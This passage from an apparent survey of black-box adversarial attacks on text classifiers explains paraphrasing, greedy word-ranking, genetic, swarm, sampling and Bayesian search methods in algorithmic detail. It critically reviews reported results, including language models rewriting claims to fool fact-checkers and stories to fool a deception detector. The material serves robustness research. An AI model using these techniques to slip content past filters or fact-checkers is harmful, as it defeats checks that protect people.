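Most of the success came from rewriting alone. Full feedback added 10 percentage points against ICL and about 5 against Sonar and Verifact. The reported margins of error are about 4 points either way, so only the gain against ICL is clearly larger than chance. Even that gain may come only partly from learning what fools the classifier. The feedback included the results of the similarity and fluency checks, so the attacker may also have wasted fewer of its ten attempts on rewrites that broke the constraints. ClaimBuster failed almost completely because it often found no match for a reworded claim,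 and Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

TextFooler and three other attacks that edit characters or words succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three newer systems. This comparison favours rewriting because the four attacks need scores, which the fact-checkers do not return, so they had to work on a substitute model, and the results might not have carried over. They also had only ten queries each, whereas TextFooler used an average of 166 on short film reviews in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

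Some of the successful rewrites may not be adversarial examples. They often contained hedges such as "reportedly" and "might", and adding "reportedly" to a false claim can make it true, because someone may have reported it. Bethany and colleagues set their similarity thresholds using people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims, but no one rated the rewrites that fooled the systems. The rewrites also changed much of the text. The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites averaged between 70 and 86 character edits away from them.

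Feedback helps only if the attacker can produce the right kind of change. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Both rewrote personal stories to try to make a classifier label a true story as invented or an invented one as true. The classifier, a version of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, was 78% accurate. Attackers had up to ten attempts per story and saw the predicted class and its probability after each. The experiment included only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

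Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, but only 4.2% of the true stories pass as invented. People succeeded 52.7% and 52.2% of the time, respectively. Pfründer and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests that Llama makes much the same changes whatever its goal, and that these changes happen to make a story look true to the classifier. People used the cues that the classifier associates with lying in a more targeted way. They overturned about half of the classifier's "truthful" verdicts with the same number of attempts as Llama, so a tester who had only Llama's results for true stories would have overestimated how hard those verdicts were to overturn.

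The human figures exclude the attacks rated least realistic. Another 349 people rated how realistically each rewrite followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the human rewrites scored lower, so Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human attacks and kept 223. The test is fairly lenient, because a rewrite can agree with a short summary and still add details that were not in the story.

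### What paraphrasing can reach

The main argument for paraphrasing is that it can make changes that word swaps cannot. A word-swap attack replaces individual words without rearranging the sentence. It cannot move a clause, split a sentence, or turn "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?", which is one of the rewrites that fooled the image-question model in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. A classifier could withstand every permitted synonym swap and still fail when a clause moves to the front. The size of the smallest change that fools it would then be infinite for word swaps, since none works, but finite for paraphrases.

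Paraphrasers also differ in which paraphrases they can produce. Back-translation tends to keep the sentence structure and change the words, while SCPN mostly does the reverse. In Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the automatic attack succeeded in 26% of comparisons and the human attacker in 25%, but at least one succeeded in 41%, so each missed many valid adversarial examples that the other found.

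Paraphrasing can also change a text's style, which single-word swaps rarely do. In Bethany and colleagues' study, the successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and much harder to read. When GPT-4o put the rewrites into plain language before fact-checking, the success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact. The complicated style therefore probably caused many of the errors, although GPT-4o also had instructions to remove ambiguous qualifiers and may have undone some changes of meaning.

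Paraphrases can also be a better test of everyday rewording than random synonym swaps, because a paraphraser chooses its words together, which makes them more likely to fit. Once people have removed the paraphrases that changed the meaning, the classifier's error rate on the rest is a reasonable estimate of how well it handles that kind of rewording. The estimate covers only the rewordings that the paraphraser tends to produce, and Llama's failure to make true stories look invented suggests that this range can be narrow.

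## How do greedy attacks decide which words or characters to change?

A greedy attack uses the victim model's scores to build an adversarial example one small edit at a time. At each step, the attacker keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct class. To use fewer queries, most greedy attacks first rank the words by how much they affect the classifier's scores, a step called *word importance ranking*, and then change words in that order.

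### The standard algorithm

Take a text x with W words and correct class y, and suppose each word has up to T possible substitutes. With F_y(x) again for the probability of the correct class, the usual attack runs as follows:

1. Submit the original text and record F_y(x).
2. Delete one word, or hide it behind a mask, and submit the result. Do this for each word in turn.
3. Sort the words by importance, which is how far the probability fell: I_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i).
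4. Take the most important word not yet tried. List its substitutes, discard those that break a constraint, and submit the text with each of the others.
5. If a substitute changes the predicted class, stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers F_y most and return to step 4.
6. Give up when the words or the query budget run out.

Ranking takes W queries and replacement takes at most W × T, so the total is at most about W + W × T, not counting the query for the original text. For a 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word, that is 1,020 queries, while the search space contains up to 10^34 altered texts. The actual number is usually much lower (TextFooler averages 166) because the constraints remove many substitutes before the attacker submits them, and the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

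The table shows how six well-known attacks rank words and what they replace them with.

| Attack | How it ranks words | What it puts in their place |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Replaces each word with an "unknown" symbol, or compares parts of the text with and without it | Typos |
| TextBugger (2018) | Ranks sentences, then deletes each word | Typos, lookalike characters and nearby words in an embedding |
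| PWWS (2019) | Combines each word's importance with the effect of its best substitute | Synonyms from WordNet |
| TextFooler (2019) | Deletes each word | Nearby words in a counter-fitted embedding |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | Masks each word | Words that BERT predicts for the position |
| BAE (2020) | Deletes each word | Words that BERT predicts for the position |

### Attacks that make typos

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which has four ways to score a word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the first score measures how the prediction changes when the unknown symbol replaces the word. The *head score* compares the predictions for "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my", and the *tail score* compares those for "favorite restaurant"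 and "restaurant". The fourth score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores.

The attack then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in each of the highest-ranked words. This works well against models with a fixed vocabulary, because they treat every word outside it as the same unknown word. One wrong letter can therefore stop the classifier from recognizing a word that a person still reads easily. BERT is less vulnerable because it splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary.

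DeepWordBug, using its tail score to choose words and limited to 30 character edits, reduced an LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets. On AG's News, a collection of short news items in four topics, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. But those items average 41 words, and each substitution changes a different word, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of the text. Unlike step 5 of the standard algorithm, DeepWordBug keeps editing until it reaches the limit, without checking whether the label has already changed. This saves queries, but it makes the number of edits a poor measure of how many the attack needed.

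TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) introduced in *TextBugger*, does check after each edit. It begins by submitting each sentence of the text separately. It drops the sentences that the victim model puts in a different class from the whole text, and starts with the one that gets the highest probability for the original class. Within a sentence, it ranks the words by deletion and tries five changes to each:

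- inserting a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighbouring letters
- replacing a letter with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard
- replacing the word with a neighbour in an embedding

It keeps the change that lowers the probability most, whereas DeepWordBug picks its typos at random.

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on commercial sentiment classifiers. On IMDB film reviews, TextBugger succeeded every time against the services that Amazon and Microsoft offered in 2018, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 68.1% of reviews against Amazon's service and 56.3% against Microsoft's. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger changed only 1.2% of the words, or two to three words in an average review, while DeepWordBug changed 10%. TextBugger had both a wider choice of edits and a better way of choosing among them, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement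 came from the way it chose.

### Attacks that swap words

PWWS, an attack by Ren and colleagues (2019), takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It tests the substitutes for every word before it ranks the words, so a word ranks highly only if it matters to the classifier and has an effective substitute. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) reran PWWS against BERT on IMDB reviews for *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. It succeeded on 97.5% of the reviews and changed 5.2% of the words, with an average of 1,584 queries.

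Testing every substitute in advance takes many queries even when the victim model is weak. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran PWWS on IMDB against three models in *BufferSearch*. It used 3,303 queries per review against a convolutional network, 3,307 against an LSTM and 3,241 against BERT. TextFooler needed 441, 497 and 694 on the same models, because it stops testing substitutes once the label changes and so can finish sooner on a weaker model.

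TextFooler closely follows the standard algorithm, with a few additions. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new class's probability to the word's importance. They leave out very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. For each remaining word, they test only the neighbours in the embedding that meet the constraints on part of speech and sentence similarity. If several substitutes change the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

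In 2019, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words, about 13 in an average review, and used 1,134 queries. TextFooler also cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%.

An embedding gives each word a single position regardless of the sentence, so "bright" has the same neighbours in "a bright student" and "a bright lamp". BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, address this with a *masked language model*, which predicts a word from the text around it. Their substitutes fit the sentence better and, as Roth and colleagues point out, are seldom rare words that would look suspicious. These attacks are slower because they run the language model on every text instead of using a fixed list of synonyms.

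A replacement word can fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, a language model might generate "dreadful" as a replacement for "superb". Attacks that use a language model to generate replacements therefore still need a constraint on meaning.

BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews and 15.4% in AG News items, according to figures that Ghosh and Rusert (2024) cite in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*. That is about 9.5 words per review but only 6.6 per news item, since news items are shorter.

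### How much the ranking helps

Gao and colleagues compared their ranking with a random choice of words. Random choice reduced the LSTM's accuracy by an average of 6.8% of its original value, a tenth of the reduction from the tail score. A ranking based on gradients also reduced the same model's accuracy less than any of the four black-box scores, even though it used the model's internals.

The results for random choice are hard to explain, however. On AG's News, it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, although an attack that misspelled 30 random words of a 41-word item would hit most of the important words by chance. On the much longer emails of the Enron spam dataset, where 30 edits change about 16% of the words, random choice lowered accuracy by 28.6 points. Random edits should do more damage to the shorter texts, so the tenfold gap may overstate the value of ranking.

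Maheshwary and colleagues found a smaller effect when they attacked BERT on IMDB with WordNet synonyms. With their own ranking, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of reviews and changed 7.5% of the words. When they took the words in random order, it still succeeded on 90.5% but changed 13.3% of the words. Both versions used queries to choose the best substitute for each word, but the random-order version skipped the ranking step and so used slightly fewer, 508 compared with 563. In that setting, a good ranking matters more for keeping the change small than for finding an adversarial example.

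Ranking words by deletion can favor words that an attack can't replace. A film's title may matter a great deal to a sentiment classifier that has learned which films people like, but the title has no synonyms. Maheshwary and colleagues also object that deletion alters the meaning of the text, so it is unclear whether the probability fell because the word was gone or because the whole text had changed.

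### When the best first edit leads the wrong way

A ranking gives each word one score, but the effect of an edit can depend on the other edits. Suppose an attacker may change three words in a text, A, B and C, and has one substitute for each. The victim model changes its answer when the probability it assigns to the correct class falls below 0.5.

| Words replaced | Probability of the correct class |
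|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.85 |
| C | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0.35 |

Replacing both B and C fools the model, but no single replacement does, so the smallest change that works is two words. B and C might be words of praise, "superb" and "moving", either of which alone would keep the classifier fairly confident that the review is positive. Replacing only one of them therefore has little effect.

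Suppose deletion ranks the words in the order A, B, C. *Ranked search*, the standard algorithm above, replaces A and reaches 0.70, then B and reaches 0.62, then C and reaches 0.35. It needs three changes, one more than the minimum.

*Full greedy search* tests every substitute in every remaining position before each edit and makes the best single change, rather than following a fixed ranking. Here it also begins with A, because 0.70 is the lowest probability that one replacement can reach. It then chooses C (0.60) over B (0.62), but still has to change B to get below 0.5. Rescoring changes the order of the edits but not their number, because the search keeps its change to A, and any successful set of changes that includes A needs all three words.

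*Beam search* keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. The number it keeps is the *beam width*, and a width of one gives full greedy search. With a width of two, the attacker tests the three single replacements and keeps the best two, A (0.70) and B (0.85). Adding a second replacement to A gives A+B (0.62) and A+C (0.60). Adding one to B gives A+B again and B+C (0.40), which changes the label. The search finds this smallest label-changing edit because it kept B, even though A scored much better on its own.

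The beam tests every possible pair in such a small example, so it could not have missed the answer. In a longer text, it could miss the answer if changing any one of a dozen other words lowered the probability more than changing B or C did, because a beam of width two would then drop both B and C after the first step.

An attacker who has found the three-word change can also shorten it by restoring the original words one at a time. Restoring A leaves B and C replaced, with a probability of 0.40, so the label is still wrong and the change to A was unnecessary. Here, one extra query reduces the result of either greedy search to the minimum. Restoring words doesn't always find the smallest change that makes the label wrong, since that change may involve words the search never replaced.

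Both greedy searches would have found the minimum if the effects of the edits added up. With one substitute per word, the k words with the largest individual effects would then lower the probability at least as much as any other k words, so replacing those first would be the best strategy. Replacing B and C would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.81 if their effects of 0.05 and 0.04 added up, but it actually lowers it to 0.40. These numbers are invented, and only benchmarks such as Yoo and colleagues' can show how often real classifiers behave this way.

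Rescoring and wider beams cost many more queries. If a search changes k words, full greedy search needs up to

T × (W + (W − 1) + … + (W − k + 1))

queries, because each round tests T substitutes in every position not yet changed. For a 20-word review with five substitutes per word and three changes, that is 100 + 95 + 90 = 285. A beam of width two needs up to 100 + 190 + 180 = 470, and ranked search needs only 20 + 15 = 35.

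The gap widens quickly as the text gets longer. To change 13 words of a 215-word review, with 50 substitutes for each, full greedy search would need up to 135,850 queries, while ranked search would need at most 865. This is why the best-known attacks rank the words only once.

### Saving queries

Even one query per word can be too many when the text is long or each call costs money. Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect finds important words by halving the text. The attacker submits the text without its first half, then without its second half, and continues with the half whose removal lowered the probability more. Narrowing a text of W words to one word takes about 2 × log₂(W) queries, or roughly 16 for a 215-word review. The attacker keeps the earlier results, so the search for the next word does not have to start over.

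In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect used an average of 17 queries to find its first word and 57 to find its first ten, while deleting every word in turn took 231. But in 583 of the reviews, its first ten words did not include the one that mattered most when deleted on its own. Halving can miss that word when the other half contains several moderately important words, because removing them together may lower the probability more and lead the search into their half.

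Ghosh and Rusert tried both methods in an attack on BERT that could replace up to 15 words with WordNet synonyms.

| Texts | Queries, deleting every word | Queries, BinarySelect | Accuracy under attack, deleting every word | Accuracy under attack, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB reviews | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

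The tradeoff looks reasonable on Yelp, where the attack used 32% fewer queries with BinarySelect and accuracy under attack was about 5 points higher. On IMDB the reduction in queries was larger, but BERT would have seemed much more robust than it was, because its accuracy under attack was 70.0% with BinarySelect and 54.4% with a more thorough ranking. On the short AG News items, BinarySelect saved no queries. It can use more queries when an attack has to change many words, because it ends up testing most of the individual words as well as the larger pieces. With no limit on the number of replacements, an attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, used 526 queries per IMDB review with BinarySelect and 407 without it.

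Maheshwary and colleagues save queries by grouping similar texts. Like PWWS, their method ranks a word by the effect of replacing it, but it does not test every substitute. It turns each altered text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and applies *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar vectors the same short code. Each code has five binary digits, each recording which side of a random plane the vector falls on. The attacker submits one text from each group that shares a code and takes the largest fall in probability as the word's score. The method assumes texts with similar vectors affect the victim model in much the same way.

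The method multiplies that score by an *attention weight*, which measures how much a neural network relies on a word when it combines the words of a text. The attacker trains a separate network on other data, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier, and takes the weights from it, so getting them requires no queries to the victim model.

With the same WordNet substitutes as PWWS, this ranking cut the number of queries against BERT on IMDB from 1,584 to 563, while the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. The share of words changed rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, so the attack gave a looser upper bound on the smallest change that fools BERT. Maheshwary and colleagues report an average reduction in queries of 75%, but that average includes comparisons with two searches that use very many queries, one of them more than 80,000 per review. Compared with TextFooler, the reductions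 range from 12% to 39%.

BufferSearch, from Lv and colleagues, reduces the number of queries in the replacement step. It records how far each substitution lowered the probability of a given class across all the texts it attacks. When the same word appears in another text of that class, the attack tests only substitutes that did well before. To select them, it ranks the substitutes by their earlier results, takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark, and uses a statistical test to keep only those that were reliably more damaging.

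Across nine combinations of model and dataset, BufferSearch used an average of 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler. Against BERT on IMDB, it needed 502 queries compared with TextFooler's 694, but it left accuracy slightly higher (11.7% versus 11.2%) and changed more of the words (4.2% versus 3.8%). The saving depends on having attacked other texts first, so it helps a tester with a thousand reviews but not an attacker trying to get one message past a filter. BufferSearch still ranks words by deleting them one at a time, so an attacker could also combine it with a ranking method that needs fewer queries.

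## What do genetic, sampling and model-guided searches add?

Genetic, sampling and model-guided attacks use extra queries or computation to avoid one or more weaknesses of greedy attacks. A greedy attack keeps every edit it makes, so a poor first choice stays in the text. If it ranks the words only once, it can also miss words that matter only in combination. And it usually carries nothing over from one text that would help with the next. Genetic, sampling and model-guided attacks all need access to the classifier's scores.

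### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of altered texts and repeatedly breeds new ones from the best. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built an attack of this kind from a small routine called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding.
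2. List up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a set distance.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding text according to a language model.
4. Submit the text with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

The attack runs Perturb on the original text 60 times to create the first generation. It stops if the best text in the population already gets the target class. Otherwise it carries that text over unchanged and breeds 59 children. Each child has two parents, which the attack draws at random in proportion to their *fitness*, the probability F_t that the victim model gives to the target class t:

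P(x_i becomes a parent) = F_t(x_i) / Σ_j F_t(x_j)

In the *crossover* step, the child takes each word from either parent with equal probability. The *mutation* step then runs Perturb on the child. With 60 texts, 20 generations and four queries per mutation, the attack needs at most about 4,800 queries.

Crossover can combine edits that a greedy search would never try together. In the invented example from earlier, the classifier's probability for the correct class fell from 0.90 to 0.70 when an attacker replaced word A, to 0.85 for B, to 0.86 for C, and to 0.40 for B and C together. Greedy search began with A and never dropped it. A genetic search's population might contain 20 texts with only A replaced, 20 with only B and 20 with only C, with fitness values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.14. A child then has about a 12% chance of having one parent with B replaced and one with C replaced, and a one-in-four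 chance of inheriting both replacements from such a pair. Each child therefore has about a 3% chance of inheriting both, but the chance that at least one of 59 children does is about 84%.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews, shortened to 100 words, and a second network that did natural language inference. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% of those in the second sentence of an inference pair. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. On 500 sentence pairs, it succeeded on 70% and changed 23% of the words on average. Those second sentences average nine words, so the limit usually allowed two changes. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times and making two other swaps changed the classification from negative to positive.

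As a baseline, Alzantot and colleagues ran Perturb repeatedly on a single text, which succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Using a population of texts therefore works much better than changing a single text when both methods choose words largely at random, but the comparison does not show that it beats a greedy attack that ranks the words first.

Twenty volunteers labelled the sentiment of 100 adversarial reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar each review was to the original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

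Alzantot and colleagues wanted to change as few words as possible, but their fitness score does not include the number of changes. The attack returns the first text that the classifier assigns to the target class, and mutation may have added unnecessary changes to that text. In the example above, a child that inherits B and C may also have A replaced before the attack submits it.

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, include closeness to the original in the fitness function. They score each text on three things: how much it changes the classifier's output, how many words it shares with the original in the same positions, and how similar the two are in meaning, as measured by a neural network. One text beats another outright only if it is at least as good on all three. The search runs until the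 population stops changing or 60 rounds have passed, even if it succeeds earlier. It then chooses from the final population by closeness and fluency.

Across three LSTM classifiers, this attack succeeded on 65.7% of SST film-review sentences, about one and a half times DeepWordBug's rate, and on 36.5% of IMDB reviews, about twice its rate. The search looks for a good compromise between the three scores, so it may not return the text with the fewest changes. The first score is also an odd choice because it uses the absolute change in probability, so a text can score well by making the classifier more confident in the *correct* answer.

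### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm optimisation, modelled on flocking birds, also keeps a population, but each member moves towards the best solutions found so far. In the version for text, a member moves by copying words from those solutions. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) combined this search with a new source of substitutes, HowNet. This database describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

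HowNet offers about 11 substitutes per word on SST-2, compared with about three from WordNet. For "pie", WordNet offers none and HowNet offers more than 60. These include "cake" and "pizza" but also "ham", so words with the same sememes can still mean different things.

The attack starts with 60 copies of the original text, each with one random word replaced. For each copy it records the version that has scored highest so far, and it also records the highest-scoring version in the whole swarm. Let x_d be the word now at position d of a text, p_d the word there in that text's own best version, and g_d the word there in the swarm's best. Each position also has a *velocity*, v_d, which the attack updates in every round:

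v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) [ I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d) ]

I(a, b) is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so the old velocity matters less and less. In an ordinary swarm the velocity is the distance a particle moves, but there is no halfway point between "film" and "movie". Zang and colleagues therefore convert the velocity into a probability of copying the word from the better text:

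P(copy at position d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d))

The attack copies words into each text in two stages, first from that text's own best version, with a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search, and then from the swarm's best, with a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. At each stage, it uses the formula above to choose which words to copy. The search therefore explores around each text separately at first and later concentrates around the swarm's best. A best version may still have the original word at some position, so copying can also undo an edit. Finally, the attack may replace one more word at random, which it does less often when the text already contains many changes.

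The printed update rule seems to have its signs reversed, because it makes copying least likely when the words differ, which is the only case where copying changes the text. Suppose a word differs from the one in both best versions and its velocity is 0. With ω at 0.8, the new velocity is −0.4 and the probability of copying is 0.40. With ω at 0.2, the probability is only 0.17. If the word matched both, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.83, but copying would have no effect. If the rule set I to −1 for matching words and 1 for different ones, the texts would move towards the best versions, as Zang and colleagues describe.

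Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of inference pairs. All the texts had between 10 and 100 words, and Zang and colleagues discarded any result with more than 25% of the words changed. Better substitutes account for part of this success. On SST-2, a greedy search with WordNet synonyms succeeded on 64.6% of the sentences. Replacing WordNet with HowNet raised this to 74.8%, replacing the greedy search with the swarm raised it to 80.9%, and doing both raised it to 91.2%. Zang and colleagues also tried a genetic search with HowNet, but its six reported success rates are identical to those of the swarm with embedding-based substitutes, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

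The swarm stops as soon as the classifier assigns the target class to any of its texts. Starting with single replacements and slowing down the mutations limits the number of changes, and the successful attacks on BERT changed 3.7% of the words in IMDB reviews and 8.2% in SST-2 sentences. Making few changes did not guarantee valid examples, since crowd workers agreed with the original label for 72.0% of the SST-2 examples that fooled BERT, compared with 90.0% for unaltered sentences. On these figures, the attack found valid adversarial examples for about 66% of the SST-2 sentences.

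The main drawback is the number of queries. In their versions of the two attacks, Yoo and colleagues estimate that the cost of genetic search grows with

generations × population × T

and that of swarm search with

generations × population × W × T

because the swarm scores every possible swap in a text before it picks one. With 60 texts, 20 rounds, 20 words and five substitutes per word, the first product is 6,000 and the second is 120,000. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) nevertheless uses a swarm for an even larger search space, in which an attacker reaches the substitutes through chains of associated words.

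### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Metropolis–Hastings sampling replaces the population with a single text that changes at random. The attacker first chooses a *target distribution*, π, which is high for the kind of text they want. At each step, the sampler draws a new text x′ from a *proposal distribution*, g(x′|x), which may depend on the current text x. It accepts the new text with probability

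α(x′|x) = min{ 1, [π(x′) × g(x|x′)] / [π(x) × g(x′|x)] }

and otherwise keeps x. Under mild conditions, a long enough run visits each text in proportion to π. The sampler always accepts a sufficiently good proposal but sometimes accepts a worse one too, and this allows it to back out of a bad edit.

For example, suppose the sampler has replaced word A in the earlier example, so that the wrong class has a probability of 0.30. It now proposes to put the original word back, which would lower that probability to 0.10. Let the target distribution be the probability of the wrong class times the probability of the text under a language model, and suppose the language model considers the text twice as probable with the original word. If the sampler is equally likely to propose the swap in either direction, then

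α = (0.10 × 2) / (0.30 × 1) = 0.67

The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and restores the original word if the number is below 0.67. From there it can replace B and then C. If it were twice as likely to propose restoring A as replacing it, α would fall to 0.33. This correction stops the sampler from favouring texts just because it proposes them often.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used this method in an attack that dates from 2019. Their target distribution is

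π(x) ∝ LM(x) × C(ỹ|x)

where LM(x) is the probability of the text under a language model and C(ỹ|x) is the probability that the victim model gives to a wrong class ỹ. The sampler goes through the text word by word and proposes to replace, insert or delete. For a replacement, two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, select 30 candidate words. The attack then draws one of them in proportion to π, which means querying the victim model for all 30. With at most 200 proposals, it needs up to 6,000 queries.

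The table compares the black-box version of this attack with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search. The victim models were an LSTM for IMDB reviews and a BiDAF network for inference. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to a separate language model.

| Texts | Search | Success rate | Queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| IMDB reviews | Metropolis–Hastings | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
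| Inference pairs | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| Inference pairs | Metropolis–Hastings | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |

The sampler is clearly better only on inference, where it had an unfair advantage because its replacements did not have to keep the original word's meaning. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed the second sentence from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier switched from "entailment" to "neutral". "Neutral" is now the right answer, so this is not an adversarial example. On IMDB, the attack was not allowed to change sentiment words or negations, and in a sample of 40 reviews, volunteers agreed with the original label 99.2% of the time.

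Yoo and colleagues left this sampler out of their 2020 comparison of search algorithms because they could not replicate its results. They also criticise Zhang and colleagues for claiming an advantage over the genetic attack without a comparable constraint on meaning. The reported success rates are therefore weak evidence for sampling as a search method.

Zhang and colleagues' sampler stops when the label changes, and its target distribution does not reward staying close to the original text. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) criticizes the sampler on the same grounds and also calls its candidate words ineffective. As its title suggests, the paper proposes another sampling attack that tries to make fewer changes.

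Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, put closeness into the target distribution:

π(x′) ∝ R(x′) + λ × Sem(x′, x)

Here x is the original text, Sem is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and λ sets how much similarity counts. R is 1 − F_y(x′), the total probability of the wrong classes, capped at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, R reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classifier gives both classes equal probability. Beyond that point, only a closer match in meaning to the original can raise π, even if the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class.

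To make a proposal, the sampler first chooses at random whether to insert, replace or remove a word. It then draws a position, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. Even a low-ranked word can be chosen, unlike in a greedy search that follows the ranking in order. For an insertion or replacement, the sampler draws a word from a language model's predictions, and for a replacement also from neighbours in an embedding. To compute the position probabilities, it has to delete each word of every newly proposed text in turn, so a step takes about W + 1 queries for a text of W words, or more than 200 for an average IMDB review.

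The attack runs for a fixed number of steps, even after it succeeds, and returns the text with the fewest changes among those that fooled the classifier. It can only choose among the texts it visited. Against a BERT-type model on AG's News, it succeeded on 81.9% of the items and changed 11.0% of the words. The same proposals without the acceptance step succeeded on only 21.4% of the items and changed 17.2% of the words, so the wider choice of edits alone does not explain the improvement. PWWS succeeded on 76.8% and the particle swarm on 67.8%, but these attacks could only replace words and took their substitutes from other sources.

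### Bayesian optimisation

Genetic and sampling attacks use earlier scores to decide which texts to keep, but not to predict the scores of texts they have not yet submitted. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) make such predictions with *Bayesian optimisation*. The attacker fits a *surrogate*, a model of the victim's scores that takes little compute to run, and uses it to choose the next queries.

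Lee and colleagues object that a greedy search with a fixed ranking changes each position at most once, so it covers very little of the search space. Bayesian optimisation also tests only a tiny share of that space, but it can change a word more than once and revise its estimate of which words matter.

The surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a text's score from the scores of similar texts and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Lee and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts s and s′ as

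k(s, s′) = σ² × Π_i exp( −1[w_i ≠ w_i′] / β_i )

where 1[w_i ≠ w_i′] is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 if they have the same word. The constant σ² sets the overall scale. Each position has its own β_i, which the attack estimates from the scores so far. If β_i is 10, changing that word multiplies the similarity by 0.90, and the surrogate expects a similar score. If β_i is 1, the factor is 0.37, and the surrogate expects that the score may change a lot. The β values thus act as a ranking of the words that the attack keeps updating.

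The quantity that the attack tries to raise is the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. Once this reaches zero, the classifier errs. To choose the next text, the attack calculates the *expected improvement*:

EI(s) = E[ max( g(s) − g*, 0 ) ]

Here g(s) is the text's unknown score and g* is the best score so far. Suppose the surrogate predicts, with no uncertainty, that one text will improve the score by 0.02. For another text, it predicts a score equal to the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second text has an expected improvement of about 0.04, so the attack tries it first. That text may well score worse, but it could also score much better, and a failed try uses only one query.

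The time needed to fit the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of results. To limit this, Lee and colleagues divide a long text into blocks of neighbouring words and search one block at a time, starting with the most important. They also fit the surrogate to a small, varied selection of the earlier results. In each round, the attack considers texts that differ from the best one so far by a single word, and submits a varied batch of those with a high expected improvement.

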